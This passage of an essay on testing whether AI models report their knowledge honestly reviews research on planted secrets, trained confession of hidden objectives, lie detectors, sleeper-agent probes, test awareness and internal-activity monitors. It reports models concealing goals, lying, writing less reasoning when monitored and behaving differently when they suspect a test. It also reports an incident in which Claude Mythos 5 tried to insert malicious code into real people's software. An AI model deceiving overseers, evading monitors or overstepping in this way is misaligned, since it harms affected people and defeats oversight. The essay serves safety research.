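| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Its answers look plausible | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Its answers are correct | Trained | Trained | Tested |

The middle row is optional. Someone who knows no French can still see that a translation of one word doesn't answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad. Penalizing such answers should leave only models that tell the truth and models that make things up convincingly. Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without this row and would be much more likely to work with it. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

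He wanted three to five categories rather than a thousand, even though models usually generalize better from more variety. Overseers will face only a few big jumps, from questions people can answer quickly to ones that need careful thought, then to ones where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and finally to ones people never get right. He also advised comparing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not, because some categories are harder than others.

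Christiano's biggest worry about the French example was that the model has probably read many honest answers to questions about French and very few convincing fabrications. Training might therefore easily produce honest answers about French but fail on subjects no human understands. A model that plays StarCraft but has never read about the game would be a better test. He also didn't expect models of that time to adopt the instrumental policy, so a good result would mostly have ruled out more ordinary failures. But he thought repeated good results should eventually make pessimists more hopeful, and that finding a model had learned to fabricate convincingly would be a real problem for the most optimistic views.

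Researchers withheld labels in much the same way in the 2026 stress tests and the experiments on quirky models. Other researchers have planted the knowledge themselves, so they know what the model has learned as well as what is true.

### Planting a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use knowledge while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word. Another obeys an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

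The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they gave the third model questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. All three kinds of model did about as well as the original models with the secret in their prompt.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. The best methods supplied the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", for the model with the secret to continue. With these methods, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They worked less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped. Reading the model's internal activity also helped the auditor, but less. The same readings from the original models were almost useless, so the information came from what the researchers had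 planted.

None of these methods trains a reporter on labels. The researchers also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, which overseers of an ordinary model wouldn't know.

Planting a secret can also give misleading results, as an early draft of the study shows. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the first and third kinds of model only on a few hundred examples about the secret. This biased the models' internal activity towards it and made the methods that read this activity look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations. They warn that secrets a model picks up over long and varied training may be more spread out and harder to find.

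### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, came closer to the criterion because they used labels that people can easily produce. They wrote 385 high-school questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations. In each conversation, the model gives one of the two answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these conversations, including the wrong answers, so that it would sometimes make mistakes and then admit them.

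They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective. While planning a day trip, for instance, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. Its instructions told it to keep the objective secret. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had one. They measured success by the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to and precision is the share of its admissions that are true. If it admitted to 97 out of 100 hidden objectives and falsely confessed in one of 100 ordinary tasks, the score would be 0.98. That was the trained model's average. The original GPT-4.1 denied everything and scored 0.

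When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden objective, depending on the task, compared with none for the original model. When the instructions included an innocent cover story, the trained model revealed just as many details in three of the four tasks.

This transfer is impressive because the training examples contained no hidden objectives and no instructions to conceal anything. It is also evidence that the reporter wasn't just predicting what an observer of the tasks would conclude. Another copy of GPT-4.1 monitored the tasks and caught almost nothing, so a reporter that predicted such an observer's conclusions would have denied having a hidden objective.

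But the objective was written in the model's prompt, and the model only had to repeat it. It admitted to the objective whether or not it had managed to carry it out. A goal or belief that a model acquires in training isn't written down anywhere, so reporting it may be much harder. The model was also less forthcoming when asked whether it had done anything harmful, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. And although the training made the model confess more, it pursued hidden objectives as successfully as before.

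### Does the model believe what it denies?

A planted lie tests honesty only if the model believes something else. Suppose researchers train a model to say that Lyon is the capital of France. The model might still believe the capital is Paris, it might now believe the capital is Lyon, or it might say "Lyon" out of something like habit. If it now believes the capital is Lyon, then "Lyon" is the honest answer, and researchers who count it as a lie will wrongly conclude that a good reporter has failed.

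In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving report that this problem is common. They found that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both the good and the bad results of earlier lie-detection studies hard to interpret. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

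Anthropic's alignment team compared honesty methods across five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of this November 2025 study, reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%, which still left about a third of the answers dishonest. Asking a model in a separate conversation whether its earlier statement was a lie detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. So these models could often recognize their own lies even though researchers had trained them to lie.

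A later Anthropic study trained separate lie detectors on 12 kinds of deception. ZenML's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it had seen in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Anthropic found that in the harder cases, trained detectors barely beat models that had only been asked to spot lies, and larger models often did better with no training. An overseer who had tested the detector only on familiar kinds of lie would have expected 0.95 on new ones too. Questions that nobody can label are probably at least as different from the training questions as one kind of lie is from another.

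### From planted knowledge to natural knowledge

Planted knowledge may be unusually easy to find. Anthropic has also studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a particular trigger. Researchers built a probe from a generic question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". The probe detected when a model was about to misbehave, and it did so across several models and triggers. It worked because the planted behaviour was highly salient in the models' internal activity. Anthropic left open whether deception that arose naturally would also be salient.

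A method that finds planted knowledge therefore may not work on natural knowledge. A failure is more informative, since a method that can't find something prominent probably won't find something faint. But a failure can also make a method look less promising than it is, because many of these models had extra training to hide what they knew, whereas nobody trained the SmartVault's predictor to hide anything.

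AI companies already rely on inferences like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. The argument rests partly on the company's experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. Anthropic says only that this experience makes such misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

It is also risky to assume that training that works on present models will work on stronger ones. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. If honesty doesn't improve with ability, a stronger model will have more knowledge that it might fail to report. The models tested are now old, and few newer ones have published results on the benchmark, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*,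 a preview of a project to repeat the tests.

Canavan and colleagues point out that nobody may notice when a method stops working. If overseers used a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss, they would have no correct answers to check its results against. They might not find out it had failed until a disaster happened.

### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments assume that a model reports the same way whether or not it thinks it is in an experiment. That assumption is becoming harder to believe. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. In 96% of cases in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

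Considering the possibility isn't the same as acting on it. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reports honestly 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the experimenters' cases, they will measure

0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 50% ≈ 97%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary use, its real rate of honesty is

0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 50% ≈ 55%

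Out of 1,000 test cases, only 40 would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The experimenters would have to find those 40, which could be difficult because the model may not write down its suspicions. Those cases may also be unusual in other ways.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion affects what models do. Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of its own tests of Mythos 5.2, using tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed, which the forum writer cheema criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Suspicion could have made the model more honest, less honest, or just more careful. OpenAI found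 that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

The evidence can be confusing. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This answer was correct but didn't predict what the model would do. It is also unclear which of the two statements, if either, the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues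 recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

Newer models behaved better in these reruns. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models suspected a test. Overseers would have the same doubt about a new honesty method that did well on a strong model.

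More realistic tests would help, but they can't eliminate the problem. A reporter that follows the instrumental policy only has to predict whether anyone will be able to check its answer, which it can do without recognizing an experiment. Because experimenters can always check the answers in their tests, while the vault's owners can't check for an undetectable theft, a capable enough reporter might distinguish the two cases however realistic the test was.

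Suspicion matters less for the older results, because GPT-4.1 and the small open models in the planted-secret experiments are much weaker than Mythos 5.2, and the original GPT-4.1 lied consistently in its tests. Suspicion mostly makes those results weaker evidence about stronger models.

### Checking reports against what happens inside the model

Overseers could check a model's answers against its written reasoning or its internal activity. Written reasoning is easier to read, and Cooney and colleagues used it to confirm what their models believed. But models can solve increasingly hard problems without it. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model tested earlier could do this only for problems of about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*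 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

That makes tools for reading internal activity more important. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a piece of the original model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and uses no labels. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so, and other methods supported this finding.

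This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so they could contain a hidden code, as the judges of ARC's prize contest feared with similar proposals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging, but the researchers still had to confirm important findings in other ways.

In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that put models' internal activity into words had become useful enough to form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use, but that the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Overseers can reasonably use such a tool to look for signs that a report is false, but they learn much less if it finds none than if it finds some.

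Simpler probes can be unreliable on unfamiliar data. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that detect it with little compute. But when EleutherAI tested five linear probes in a lie-detection contest, each one rated lies as significantly more honest than truths on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Jayabahu's probe failed in the same way.

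An internal check adds most when it fails in different cases from the test of the model's answers. Suppose the test passes 10% of dishonest reporters and the internal check misses 20% of them. If their failures are unrelated, only 2% of dishonest reporters get past both, but if every dishonest reporter that passes the test also gets past the internal check, 10% still do. That could easily happen when the internal check is a probe trained on the same labels as the reporter, because the probe and the reporter may both have learned to track what people believe.

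Overseers also weaken a check by training against it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that models trained to satisfy a lie detector could become honest or could learn to evade it. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies and when the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. A model that passes the detector after such training might be honest or evasive, so overseers would need another check that they had not used in training to find out which.
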